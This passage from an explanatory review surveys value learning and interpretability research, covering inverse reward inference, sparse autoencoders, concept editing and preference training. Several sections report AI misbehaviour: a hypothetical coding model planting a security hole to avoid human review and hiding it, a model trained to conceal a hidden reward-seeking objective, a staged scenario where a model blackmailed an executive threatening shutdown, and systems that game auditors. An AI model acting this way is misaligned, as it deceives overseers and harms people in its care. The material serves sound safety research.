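P(R, T~ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, T~) × P(R, T~).

Here the probability of the behaviour is the probability that someone who planned with T~ to obtain R would act that way.

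They use an earlier theorem to limit how much it can matter if the learner ignores construals. Compare the policy learned with construals and the policy learned without them, both used in the real task. The difference in total reward satisfies

difference ≤ [γ × Rmax / (1 − γ)²] × D.

Rmax is the largest reward for a single step, and γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. D is the greatest mismatch between T and T~ for any action, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, so it ranges from 0 to 2. With γ = 0.9, Rmax = 1 and D = 0.1, the limit is 9.

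Rane and colleagues take this as a warning that the risk grows quickly with the mismatch. But the formula gives only an upper limit on the loss, and that limit is loose when the mismatch is large. If a person thinks an open door is locked, D is 2 and the formula gives a limit of 180, but with γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the total rewards of any two policies can differ by at most 20. The simulations are better evidence that construals matter.

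The simulations used small mazes. Rane and colleagues explain them with a story about Alice, who is looking for coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can enter only through a building. If she doesn't realise the building is unlocked, she will go to the restaurant, and an observer may think she likes it better.

Each building in the mazes was a three-by-three block of squares. The simulated walkers could cross the light blue squares, called notches, but not the dark blue ones. Each maze had a pink goal and a yellow goal. The walkers differed in which goal they preferred and whether they knew about notches, which gave four scenarios. Each walker went through three mazes.

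In the difficult scenario, the walker preferred pink and overlooked the notches. This walker could find a way to the pink goal in only one maze, and went to the yellow goal in the other two. The learner that inferred only the reward concluded confidently, and wrongly, that the walker preferred yellow, while the learner that inferred the reward and the construal together concluded that the walker preferred pink. The two learners did equally well in the scenarios where the walker understood notches.

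A simplified calculation shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a walker who thinks both goals are reachable goes to the preferred one 90% of the time, and a walker who thinks only one is reachable always goes to that one. The walker goes to pink in the first maze and yellow in the other two, and pink is reachable without notches only in the first.

| Explanation | Probability of the three visits |
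|---|---|
| Knows about notches, prefers pink | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Knows about notches, prefers yellow | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Overlooks notches, prefers pink | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Overlooks notches, prefers yellow | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

A learner that considers only the first two rows gives yellow a probability of 90%. A learner that considers all four explanations, and starts by treating them as equally likely, gives pink about 83%. Most of the useful evidence comes from the first maze. Without it, the probability of pink falls to about 36%, because a walker who never sees a way to the pink goal gives no sign of wanting it.

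Rane and colleagues also showed replays of the walks to 100 people and asked them which goal each walker preferred and whether the walker realised that the notches were open. In the difficult scenario 70% named the right goal, and in each of the other three 98% or 99% did. People's inferences about the reward had a correlation of 0.970 with those from joint inference and 0.757 with those from the reward-only method.

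These correlations come from only four scenarios, so they are weak evidence about how closely people's reasoning matches the joint method. The instructions also told participants that notches are hard to see and that people who overlook them may think some goals are inaccessible. The 70% therefore shows that most people can use this explanation when someone suggests it, but not that they would have thought of it themselves.

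The joint learner had similar help, because the researchers gave it a short list of construals that included the right one. They acknowledge that such a hard-coded model would be insufficient in the real world, where a person might overlook countless other features. Their method is also still subject to Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because it relies on the assumption that people plan fairly well within a simplified picture, though this is much more plausible than assuming they plan perfectly.

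### Inferring values from other values

Even if a learner interpreted every action correctly, those actions would reveal only a small part of what people care about. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalisation problem. He doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but nothing he has done shows it. The problem gets worse as an AI becomes more capable, because it can bring about more outcomes that people have never had to seek or avoid.

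He argues that human values are more predictable than they look, because people value many things as means to other things. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten the cousin's health. A learner could similarly infer that Miriam values being vaccinated if it knows that she wants to avoid flu and believes that vaccination helps.

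His formula gives the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x).

Here r(o) is what the person thinks o is worth in itself. Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value from another outcome x, according to the person's beliefs. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes vaccination lowers her risk from 20% to 5%. The impact is (−100 × 0.05) − (−100 × 0.20) = 15. If she values the resulting sore arm at −2, vaccination is worth 13 to her. If she came to believe she was already immune, it would be worth −2.

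An ordinary utility function could record that Miriam prefers being vaccinated to not being vaccinated, but not why. A learner that treated vaccination as rewarding in itself might arrange a second, unnecessary injection, which a model that included her reason would prevent.

The same reasoning could lead a learner to reject the care home's injections even if nobody had labelled them. Residents want to eat, talk and show pain, and an injection that froze their faces would interfere with all three. This is an advantage over a network trained on photographs, but it depends on getting the residents' basic values right. If the learner modelled them as valuing smiling for its own sake, it could make flawless inferences and still favour the injections.

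Finding the basic values is difficult for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave, and the inferences also require knowing what people believe. De Font-Reaulx asks what an AI should do for someone who values smoking only because they wrongly think it harmless. The formula gives smoking a positive value if it uses the smoker's own beliefs, but might give it a negative value if it uses accurate ones. He leaves open which beliefs to use. On reflection, people would probably favour accurate beliefs here, but an AI that regularly replaced people's beliefs with its own would also need to be right about the facts.

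### Knowledge that the objective leaves out

Even if a model has learned what people value, the fourth step, making those values the planner's objective, can fail. Dragan says that about ten years ago she worried that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a carefully built house of cards because it couldn't predict that anyone would mind. Google's Gemini models can now predict this. She now worries that a system will predict what people would disapprove of but pursue an objective that leaves those predictions out.

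Dragan gives a hypothetical example in which developers reward a coding model when its changes to a program go into use. The model learns the objective of getting as many changes into use as possible. Once it has wider permissions, the best plan by that objective might be to plant a security hole that would let it make later changes without human review. A model that could devise this plan would probably also know that nobody wanted it. Dragan argues that this knowledge makes matters worse, because it gives the model a reason to hide what it is doing.

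Dragan finds it promising to ask the model what people want and use its answers as the objective, but says the answers are too unstable. She describes asking a model whether, if really improving people's lives were too costly, it would do something that merely made them think they were happy. It said no when asked for a yes or no with an explanation, because the happiness would be fake, but yes when asked only for a yes or no. Her talk is from October 2024, and newer models may be more consistent. But a planner that optimised such answers would search through many descriptions of each plan, and a single misleading description that produced a "yes" could be enough for it to choose a bad plan.

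### Models of people and manipulation

The approach requires a system that understands people well, which could also help it deceive them. Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI make this objection in an essay on human models, writing that modelling humans is "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small error in building the system could turn modelling into manipulation. They add that the worst outcomes require knowledge of human values. If a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of the objective, a system that solved abstract puzzles would fail to solve them, while one that knew exactly what people wanted would bring about the opposite.

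Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that modelling humans makes a system harder to check. Suppose an AI designs a transport network for a new city, and human auditors approve 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. If the AI knows about transport but nothing about the auditors, and 80% of its designs are good, then about 97% of the designs that pass will be good. Now suppose it also models the auditors and produces only designs they will approve. Every design then passes, so if 80% are still good, only 80% of the approved designs are good, and the audit has added no information. They compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject.

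The obvious way to avoid these risks is to build systems that don't model people, and Kumar and Garrabrant want more research on this. They acknowledge several difficulties. Without a model of people, developers would have to specify every task completely, but the reason for learning values was that nobody can write them down. Even a transport problem contains information about the people who will use the network. Systems that model humans may also perform better. And a system trained on human text will learn about people whether or not its developers intend it to, so the proposal suits a system trained in an artificial world better than a language model.

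Christiano and colleagues suggest a more limited protection for systems that do model people. They would separate the people who evaluate a possible future from the people who live in it. If the care-home system proposed a future in which it had persuaded everyone to be satisfied with very little, people in a different possible future would ask the AI what would happen and then judge the proposal. Making the residents easier to please would therefore not raise the score.

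This removes one reason to manipulate people, but, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the evaluators might have different preferences from the people whose lives they judge. The evaluators would also depend on the AI's account of a future they could not see. If its reporter was a human simulator, it would tell them what an observer of that future would believe, so a resident who had been talked out of all her complaints might seem content to them too.

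## Finding and changing concepts inside a model

A reporter that outputs what an observer would believe gives no warning when the observer is wrong. Developers could examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on its answers. If the care-home network scores contentment by detecting smiles, some feature inside it should respond to smiles, and the score should fall when developers suppress that feature. They could then judge whether the feature matches what people mean by contentment. If it doesn't, they could remove it, replace it, or train the network to use a better one.

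Single units are a poor place to look for concepts, because the directions of different features in a network often overlap. One unit might respond to smiles, piano keys and white fences. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate such mixtures.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activity of the first. Let x be the list of numbers that one layer of the model produces for a word. The autoencoder turns x into a longer list, z, with one entry for each feature in its dictionary, and then tries to rebuild x from z:

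z = σ(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b.

W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and σ is a simple function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt list,

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²,

while allowing only a few entries of z to differ from zero. Some versions encourage this by adding a penalty, λ Σ|z_i|, to the loss. Others keep the K largest entries and set the rest to zero.

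Suppose x = (3, 4), b is zero and only one feature may be active. If the dictionary contains only the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the autoencoder's best reconstruction is (0, 4), with a loss of 9. If it also contains (0.6, 0.8), that feature at strength 5 rebuilds x exactly. Training therefore favours directions that match common patterns.

The loss does not reward directions for being meaningful to people. Researchers label a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most and asking a person or a language model what those texts have in common.

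### Safety features in a reward model

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used this tool to look for the features behind a reward model's judgements of safety. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons, then trained autoencoders with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. For each feature they added up its activity over all the preferred replies, h⁺, and all the rejected ones, h⁻, and calculated

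s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C).

C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ across features, and it stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If h⁺ = 300, h⁻ = 100 and C = 100, then s = 0.4.

GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, based on texts that activated them. The researchers kept 32 features with a rating of 5. In a separate check on 500 random features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than 2 points.

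They then reversed the labels of the training comparisons in which the 32 features most strongly favoured the preferred reply, and trained new reward models on the corrupted data. The table gives the smaller model's test scores with 5% of the labels reversed.

| How they chose the labels to reverse | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the difference in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
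| By the safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

The features had evidently identified comparisons from which the model learned about safety in particular. Discarding the 4% of comparisons that scored lowest on the features raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. These gains are modest, since discarding comparisons at random could change the smaller model's score by about a point.

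In a more direct test, Shi and colleagues multiplied one feature's activity by five while a reward model scored replies. The scores of preferred replies rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety comparisons, but only by 0.02 in 20 ordinary ones. This is good evidence that the reward depended on that feature, though they describe the test as preliminary.

The labels are less convincing. The top-ranked feature had a score of 0.59, so it was more active in preferred replies, yet GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harm. It may respond to the subject of harm, including in replies that refuse to help. Another feature is listed as unsafe under the title "harmful or unsafe content", but GPT-4o and the human annotator both described texts that stress avoiding harm. One of its examples is a rejected reply that refuses to explain a move in a video game because it is not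 "safe". This feature may respond to cautious language, whether or not the caution makes sense. Suppressing it because of its title could make the model less careful.

### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find an objective that a language model was hiding. They first taught the model 52 false claims about what reward models score highly, for example that they give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. They then trained the model to act on some of these claims and to conceal this. The model also acted on claims it had not been trained to act on, so it seems to have learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

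Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the model had learned it. Three identified the objective, using sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team failed; it could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data. Because the successful teams had several kinds of access, the result doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed. The task was easier than some real audits would be, because the training documents stated the false claims explicitly.

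Researchers have since tried other tools on the same kind of model. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses differences in the scores that models give to possible next words. It picked out words including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in another of the false claims. "AI" also ranked highly, which pointed to what the claims had in common.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists words that a model's internal activity disposes it to say, now or later. Let h be the activity at some layer and h_final the activity at the last layer, from which the model chooses its next word. The lens calculates

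J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

over 1,000 prompts, covering the effect of h on the current position and every later one. J estimates how a small change in h would usually change what the model goes on to say. Multiplying J by h, and then applying the model's own method of scoring words, gives the list.

"Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of the hidden-objective model's replies, even when the question was 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in a baseline model. An older method, which reads a middle layer as if it were the last one, found neither word in the hidden-objective model.

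Gurnee and colleagues knew which two words to look for, though. Other auditors would have had to notice them in a list that also contained "assistant", "bot" and "prompt". A more serious limit for alien concepts is that the basic lens can only output words in the model's vocabulary. If a model were pursuing something that has no word, the lens might list a few related words or nothing useful. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that well-practised misbehaviour might not pass through the activity the lens reads.

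### Removing, replacing and adding concepts

Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to study why Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in a staged scenario. As an email assistant, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Before the model replied, the lens listed "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but did so in 13 after the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly on recognising a test, though in most of the other runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

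Replacing a concept can change a model's reasoning in a predictable way. In an example from Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they replaced the internal direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

A similar replacement had only a partial effect on a Spanish passage. After the researchers changed "Spanish" to "French", Claude said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. A model can therefore use one representation to reason about something and another to carry out a practised skill. If developers corrected the concept of contentment that a system uses to reason about residents, its practised behaviour might still depend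 on smiles.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, intervenes while the model is still learning. Researchers first find candidate directions, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, and read the texts that activate them to decide which concepts are unwanted. During training they then subtract each unwanted direction from the model's activity:

h′ = h − (h · v)v,

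where v is the direction, scaled to length 1. If h = (5, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h · v = 3 and h′ = (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along v. The model can't reduce its loss by using a direction that is always zero, so it has to fit the examples in another way. After training, the researchers leave its activity alone.

Casademunt and colleagues tried this on the insecure-code training that causes emergent misalignment. The method cut misaligned answers about tenfold without changing the training data or making the model worse at the training task. This suggests that researchers can influence which of several fitting concepts a model learns. In the care home, they could block the direction for smiles while the network learned from the nurses' labels. The network might then use posture and appetite, but it might also use the lighting, or a second smile feature that nobody had found,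 because researchers can only block the unwanted concepts they have recognised.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to add concepts instead. They took records of Claude Haiku 4.5 working on tasks, cut them off partway and asked the model to reflect. They trained it only on reflections that applied ethical principles to the task. The model then behaved better on tasks where nobody interrupted it. Removing the newly active directions for words such as "ethical" and "honest" largely reversed the improvement.

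### Teaching people a machine's concepts

These methods mostly look for concepts that people can name. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim argues that people also need to expand their vocabulary. She compares the problem to explaining *jeong*, a Korean word for a slow-growing affection somewhere between liking and love. Someone from elsewhere has to learn a lot about Korean culture to understand it. Kim expects the gap between people and machines to be wider, because they don't share basic facts of life such as having a family or wanting to survive.

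Kim supports her case with the history of saliency maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. In 2018, she and her colleagues found that maps from a trained network looked almost the same as maps from a network with random weights. She blames the habit of assuming that machines think in terms people already have. But a map that barely depends on the weights would also fail on a network whose concepts were entirely human, so the finding is stronger evidence against the maps than for hidden concepts.

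A study of chess gives her argument better support. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned the game by playing against itself, without human examples. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that explained its plans. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with weaker lines it had considered. They looked for a direction v such that

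v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activity along the preferred and weaker lines. Among the directions that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which keeps most entries at zero. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

They then tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from example positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. To find concepts new to people, they kept only those they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

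Four of the world's top grandmasters tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages are consistent with each test having 12 puzzles for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the players' combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52, and the fourth player gained only one. There was no comparison group, so practice or easier puzzles might explain part of the improvement.

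One concept was to provoke a small weakness in the opponent's pawns, which in one line let the player give up the queen for long-term advantage. The grandmaster who studied it found none of AlphaZero's four plans at first and two out of four afterwards. Teaching another concept, which favoured space over material, didn't work. A player found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson, but rejected its move in a later puzzle because the opponent seemed able to keep an extra pawn. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another.

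The study shows that people can learn at least some unfamiliar machine concepts from examples, without anyone putting them into words. It can't show how many are too hard for people to learn, because the researchers had already discarded the concepts that another network failed to learn. Chess also has a clear winner, so AlphaZero's record of wins gave players good reason to trust its moves over their own. A system with a strange concept of contentment would have no such record.

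### New words for model concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining words for concepts that people and models don't share. Their example is a unit that OpenAI researchers named the "sentiment neuron" in 2017 because its activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name can lead people to assume that the unit measures what they mean by sentiment. A new name, such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", would remind them that the model's concept only overlaps with theirs.

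One objection is that a long enough description in existing words would serve just as well. Hewitt and colleagues reply that short words are easier to combine, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse". Another objection is that larger models will converge on human concepts anyway. They reply that systems that surpass people are likely to have more concepts that people lack. But they accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it.

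In the follow-up paper *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the embedding of a new word. The training prompts used the word to ask for a kind of answer, and the replies had some property such as being short, flattering or wrong. Across seven properties, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's usual replies and the training replies.

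The researchers then asked the model what the new words meant, and tested each explanation by putting it into the prompt in place of the word. The explanations closed 83% of the gap on average, but some left a lot out. The word that made the model overuse "like" closed the whole gap, while the model's explanation of that word closed only 32%.

When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word that produced one-sentence answers, it suggested "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym, because the models treat it as a request for brevity and people don't. An explanation can therefore help people predict what a model will do without giving them a correct idea of the concept.

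### Probes, missing features and unreliable labels

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests. A linear probe is a simpler tool, a single direction that researchers fit to labelled examples. The team's probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of request that were not in their training data. No single autoencoder feature was adequate, and combinations of about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

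Autoencoders have sometimes done better. In the 2026 study of unstable reward models, their features detected reworded replies far more accurately than averaged raw activity did. They can also reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, whereas training a probe requires labelled examples of the concept. It may make sense to explore a model with an autoencoder and then train probes to monitor the concepts it finds.

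Dictionaries also omit features. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but a dictionary of about 34 million features covered only around 60% of them. Rare concepts tend to be missing because omitting them adds little to the average training loss. If omitting a feature adds 4 to the squared error whenever the feature is active, and it is active in 1 text out of 100,000, the average loss rises by only 0.00004. For a feature active in 1 text out of 100, the rise is 1,000 times as large. These omissions matter because a maximiser may create situations that were rare in training.

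More specialised training can make an autoencoder's features more useful. When Shi and colleagues left out the stage that trained their autoencoder on safety data, its features became less useful for choosing which labels to corrupt. Reversing 1% of the labels lowered the safety score only to 88.1, compared with 79.7 for the full method. Researchers can also measure how much of a model's activity an autoencoder fails to rebuild, but they can't tell from this what is missing.

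Even a feature in the dictionary may have a misleading label. A label fits the texts that people have read, but it can fail in new situations, just as a learned concept can fail outside its training examples. Suppose a feature labelled "contentment" also responds to sedation, and 1 in 1,000 of the texts that activate it describes a sedated person. Someone who reads 100 of these texts has about a 90% chance of seeing no such case. The agreement between GPT-4o and the human raters in *SAFER* doesn't remove this problem, because both judged the same texts.

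Defenders of interpretability can reply that access to a model's internals allows tests that ordinary examples don't. Researchers can search by computer for unusual inputs that strongly activate a feature, then check whether its label fits them. They can also inspect a plan before the system acts on it. If the injections scored highly because a smile feature was more active than in any earlier photograph, that would be a good reason to stop and ask the nurses. But mild sedation might activate the contentment feature to an ordinary degree and pass unnoticed.

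These checks are more trustworthy when the system has not been trained to pass them. If developers rewarded the care-home system for activating the contentment feature, that feature would become a new proxy. The system would look for whatever state of the residents activates the feature most, which could be one that none of the researchers' texts described.

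## Learning from human feedback and extending concepts to new cases

If people can keep judging what the system does, they don't have to describe every possible state of the residents in advance. A fixed set of labels covers only situations people have already met or imagined. Feedback during use adds labels for situations the system itself has brought about, where a learned concept is most likely to be wrong. Fresh comparisons stopped Christiano and colleagues' agent from exploiting weaknesses in its learned reward in this way. How much feedback helps depends on when it arrives and how much each answer reveals about the concept.

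### When a correction arrives in time

The care-home system has a budget of 10 units. Each unit it spends on well-being raises well-being by 1, and each unit it spends on fixing faces into smiles lowers well-being by 5. Suppose it starts with faces, spending 1 unit a day, and the nurses visit every evening. On the first evening they find the fixed smiles and label them "not content", and the network retrains overnight. The system then spends the remaining 9 units on well-being, which ends at −5 + 9 = 4.

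If the system has spent x on faces before the correction, well-being ends at 10 − 6x.

| When the correction arrives | Spent on faces | Final well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Before the system acts | 0 | 10 |
| After half a day | 0.5 | 7 |
| After one day | 1 | 4 |
| After two days | 2 | −2 |
| After ten days | 10 | −50 |

The residents end up better off than they started only if the nurses step in before the system has used a sixth of its budget. A system that could use its whole budget in one afternoon would finish before the evening visit.

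The table assumes that the harm lasts. If faces recovered fully once the injections stopped, a correction after one day would leave well-being at 9. The table also assumes that one correction is enough. The network might learn only that injections are bad, and the system might then use adhesive tape instead. If that took another day to correct, well-being would end at −2.

Above all, the nurses have to see the residents in person. If they saw only photographs, they would label the fixed smiles "content", and their feedback would confirm the error.

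### Asking where the candidates disagree

It is best to correct the system before it acts, so it makes sense for the system to ask questions first. Suppose eight equally likely concepts fit every label so far. Asking about an everyday photograph on which all eight agree provides no information. If one concept disagrees with the other seven, the answer provides about 0.54 bits on average, and if they split four against four, it provides 1 bit. To separate smiling from contentment, the system could ask about a resident who grins for a group photograph during a migraine.

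A question can be worth asking first even if another would rule out more candidate concepts. If the candidates disagree about both black-and-white photographs and injections, the disagreement about injections is more urgent to settle, because a maximiser might order injections.

A method called ReQueST automates the search for valuable questions. It learns a simulator from recordings, then generates the imagined behaviour that would be most informative for people to judge. Nobody gets hurt, because the behaviour is only imagined. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) compared ReQueST with a simpler approach in a car-racing game. A person drove in the learned simulator for about five minutes, then labelled clips from those drives.

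ReQueST took over three minutes to compute each clip, so the person spent about four hours in total waiting for its best model. The person's own clips were also more varied, scoring 25.64 on a measure of diversity, compared with 14.38 for ReQueST's. Agents trained on the person's clips earned more points, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.06, with ten test drives per model).

ReQueST produced some situations that the person's drives had missed. Kazantzidis and colleagues think these were probably rare cases that the agent did not need to prioritise. That is reasonable for a racing game, but the harm from an alien concept may occur in rare cases that nobody thought of. Kazantzidis and colleagues also suggest combining the approaches, which seems better for a value learner.

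The system can only use questions of this kind to choose among the candidate concepts it has. If all eight concepts were versions of "smiling", they would all classify a fixed smile the same way, so the system would not ask about it.

### Staying near known examples

A system could also avoid unfamiliar options. In a 2016 research agenda, Jessica Taylor and colleagues at MIRI asked how to train a classifier whose concepts exclude highly atypical examples, and called these conservative concepts. A conservative concept of a burrito would cover the kinds people already make and exclude one with a self-replicating robot inside. In the care home, the system could arrange visits and meals, but it would treat injections as outside the concept of contentment, however high their score.

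The boundary has to enclose situations, not just scores, because a little spending on faces would keep the smile score within its ordinary range.

Choosing how tight to make the boundary is hard. Suppose a system accepts a situation only if each of its features falls within the middle 99% of values found in the situations people have labelled. With 20 independent features, it accepts about 82% of ordinary situations, but with 500 it accepts fewer than 1%. A looser boundary accepts more ordinary situations but also more strange ones.

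A conservative boundary also depends on the features used to measure distance. An adversarial photograph of a dog is extremely close to the original when measured in pixels, so the boundary needs sensible dimensions, and finding those was part of the original problem. The boundary also rules out good ideas, such as a new painkiller, until people have approved them. The approach works best if the system asks people when it reaches the boundary.

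### Reasons as well as preferences

Since a preference doesn't reveal its reason, Kazantzidis and colleagues collected reasons as well, using a method with four steps:

1. They recorded 600 drives in the game and trained a world model, which predicts the next image from the current one and the driver's action. The recordings contained no scores.
2. A person drove ten times inside the world model, for about 30 seconds each time, and sometimes left the road on purpose.
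3. The person looked at 500 pairs of short clips and said whether each clip was safe, meaning that the car stayed off the grass. Only if both were safe did the person say which was better. A reward model learned from the answers.
4. In the original game, a planner imagined many sequences of actions, picked the one with the highest predicted reward, carried out its first few actions and planned again.

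The reasons determined the target probability that the first clip is better. The target was 1 if only the second clip was unsafe, 0.75 if both were safe and the person preferred the first, and 0.5 for a tie. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score lead of log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, gives a probability of 0.75. No finite lead gives a probability of 1, so training keeps widening the score gap between safe and unsafe clips. Without reasons, every preference had a target of 1, including preferences about speed.

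Kazantzidis and colleagues state a theorem that such reward models prioritise safety. Their proof shows only that safety answers affect the model more while it is uncertain, so the driving results are better evidence. The agent trained with reasons slowed down for bends and drove on the grass significantly less than agents trained on preferences alone, but it earned significantly fewer points than the better of those agents. Giving reasons took the person only about half a second longer per question. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning in the game itself spent about 50,000 steps on the grass during training.

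A second person's answers produced an agent that never went on the grass in its tests. The two people disagreed on about 2% of the safety questions they both answered and about 23% of the other questions.

In a harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, the researchers could change the agent's priorities by changing the targets. When they gave potholes slightly less weight than grass, the agent almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Priorities also affected one another. When car collisions counted for less, the agent hit more potholes too because other cars pushed it into them.

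In another test, the agent coped when Kazantzidis and colleagues changed the colour of either the grass or the road, but did much worse when they changed both. They think the reward model had probably learned to seek grey and avoid green. The person giving the reason "unsafe" knew it meant driving on grass, but the model received the reason only as a stronger label. A reason that named the feature, such as "because it is grass, whatever its colour", might help the model generalise better, but only if it could connect the words with the right part of the image.

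### Ties that weaken a misleading cue

If people already suspect that a cue is misleading, they can show the network that it doesn't matter. For example, a nurse might photograph the same resident twice within a minute, once smiling for the camera and once not, and rate the resident as equally content in both. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) train language models on such pairs, called ties. The two replies in a tie are equally good but differ in a spurious feature, one that correlates with people's choices in the data but isn't a reason for them.

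More data of the same kind doesn't remove a spurious feature. If preferred replies are usually longer, or if length correlates with something people value, the pattern will persist even in a million comparisons. Moya and others showed that adding ties reduces reliance on such features.

The method works with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A reply's score is β × log(its probability now / its probability before this training), for a chosen constant β. Let g be the gap between the scores of the two replies in a tie. Training picks the winner by a coin flip, so the expected loss is

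−½ [log sigmoid(g) + log sigmoid(−g)].

The loss has a minimum of about 0.69 at g = 0 and rises to about 1.13 at g = 2. The push towards equal scores is proportional to tanh(g/2), which is 0 at g = 0 and about 0.76 at g = 2, so a tie that the model already scores equally produces no update.

Moya and colleagues propose two ways to choose the most useful ties. The first estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on the spurious feature, accounting for how the rest of the model would adjust. The second takes less computation because it picks the ties with the largest gaps, which only requires running the model. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how the ties vary, the second method is the best rule that uses gaps alone.

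They tested both on two artificial tasks. In one, a model chose between hotels whose real value depended mainly on price, distance and star rating. Seven other details, such as the building's age and the size of its lobby, correlated with value in training, but the correlation was reversed in the test. In the other task, the safe reply was always the right choice. It usually contained more blue-diamond emojis than the alternative in training and fewer in the test. The table gives the accuracy in these reversed tests.

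| Task and model | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest gaps | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Llama 1B | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Emojis, Llama 1B | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
| Hotels, Qwen 4B | 27.2% | 62.6% | about 82% |
| Emojis, Qwen 4B | 63.4% | 71.1% | about 80% |

With no ties, accuracy on hotels was 30.5% for Llama and 12.7% for Qwen, so Qwen, the larger model, relied more heavily on the irrelevant details. The Qwen figures come from a single run. The less resource-intensive rule did about as well as the more intensive one on hotels with Llama, and better on emojis.

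These results come from models trained on the comparisons and the ties together. Moya and colleagues also took a model that had already learned the cue and trained it further with ties, which is closer to correcting a system in use. With all 2,000 ties, Llama's accuracy on the reversed hotels rose to 80.2%. But its measured sensitivity to the irrelevant details also rose slightly, from 27.4 to 32.8, whereas training with ties from the start brought sensitivity down to 0.5. A corrected model can therefore give better answers while still responding strongly to the cue.

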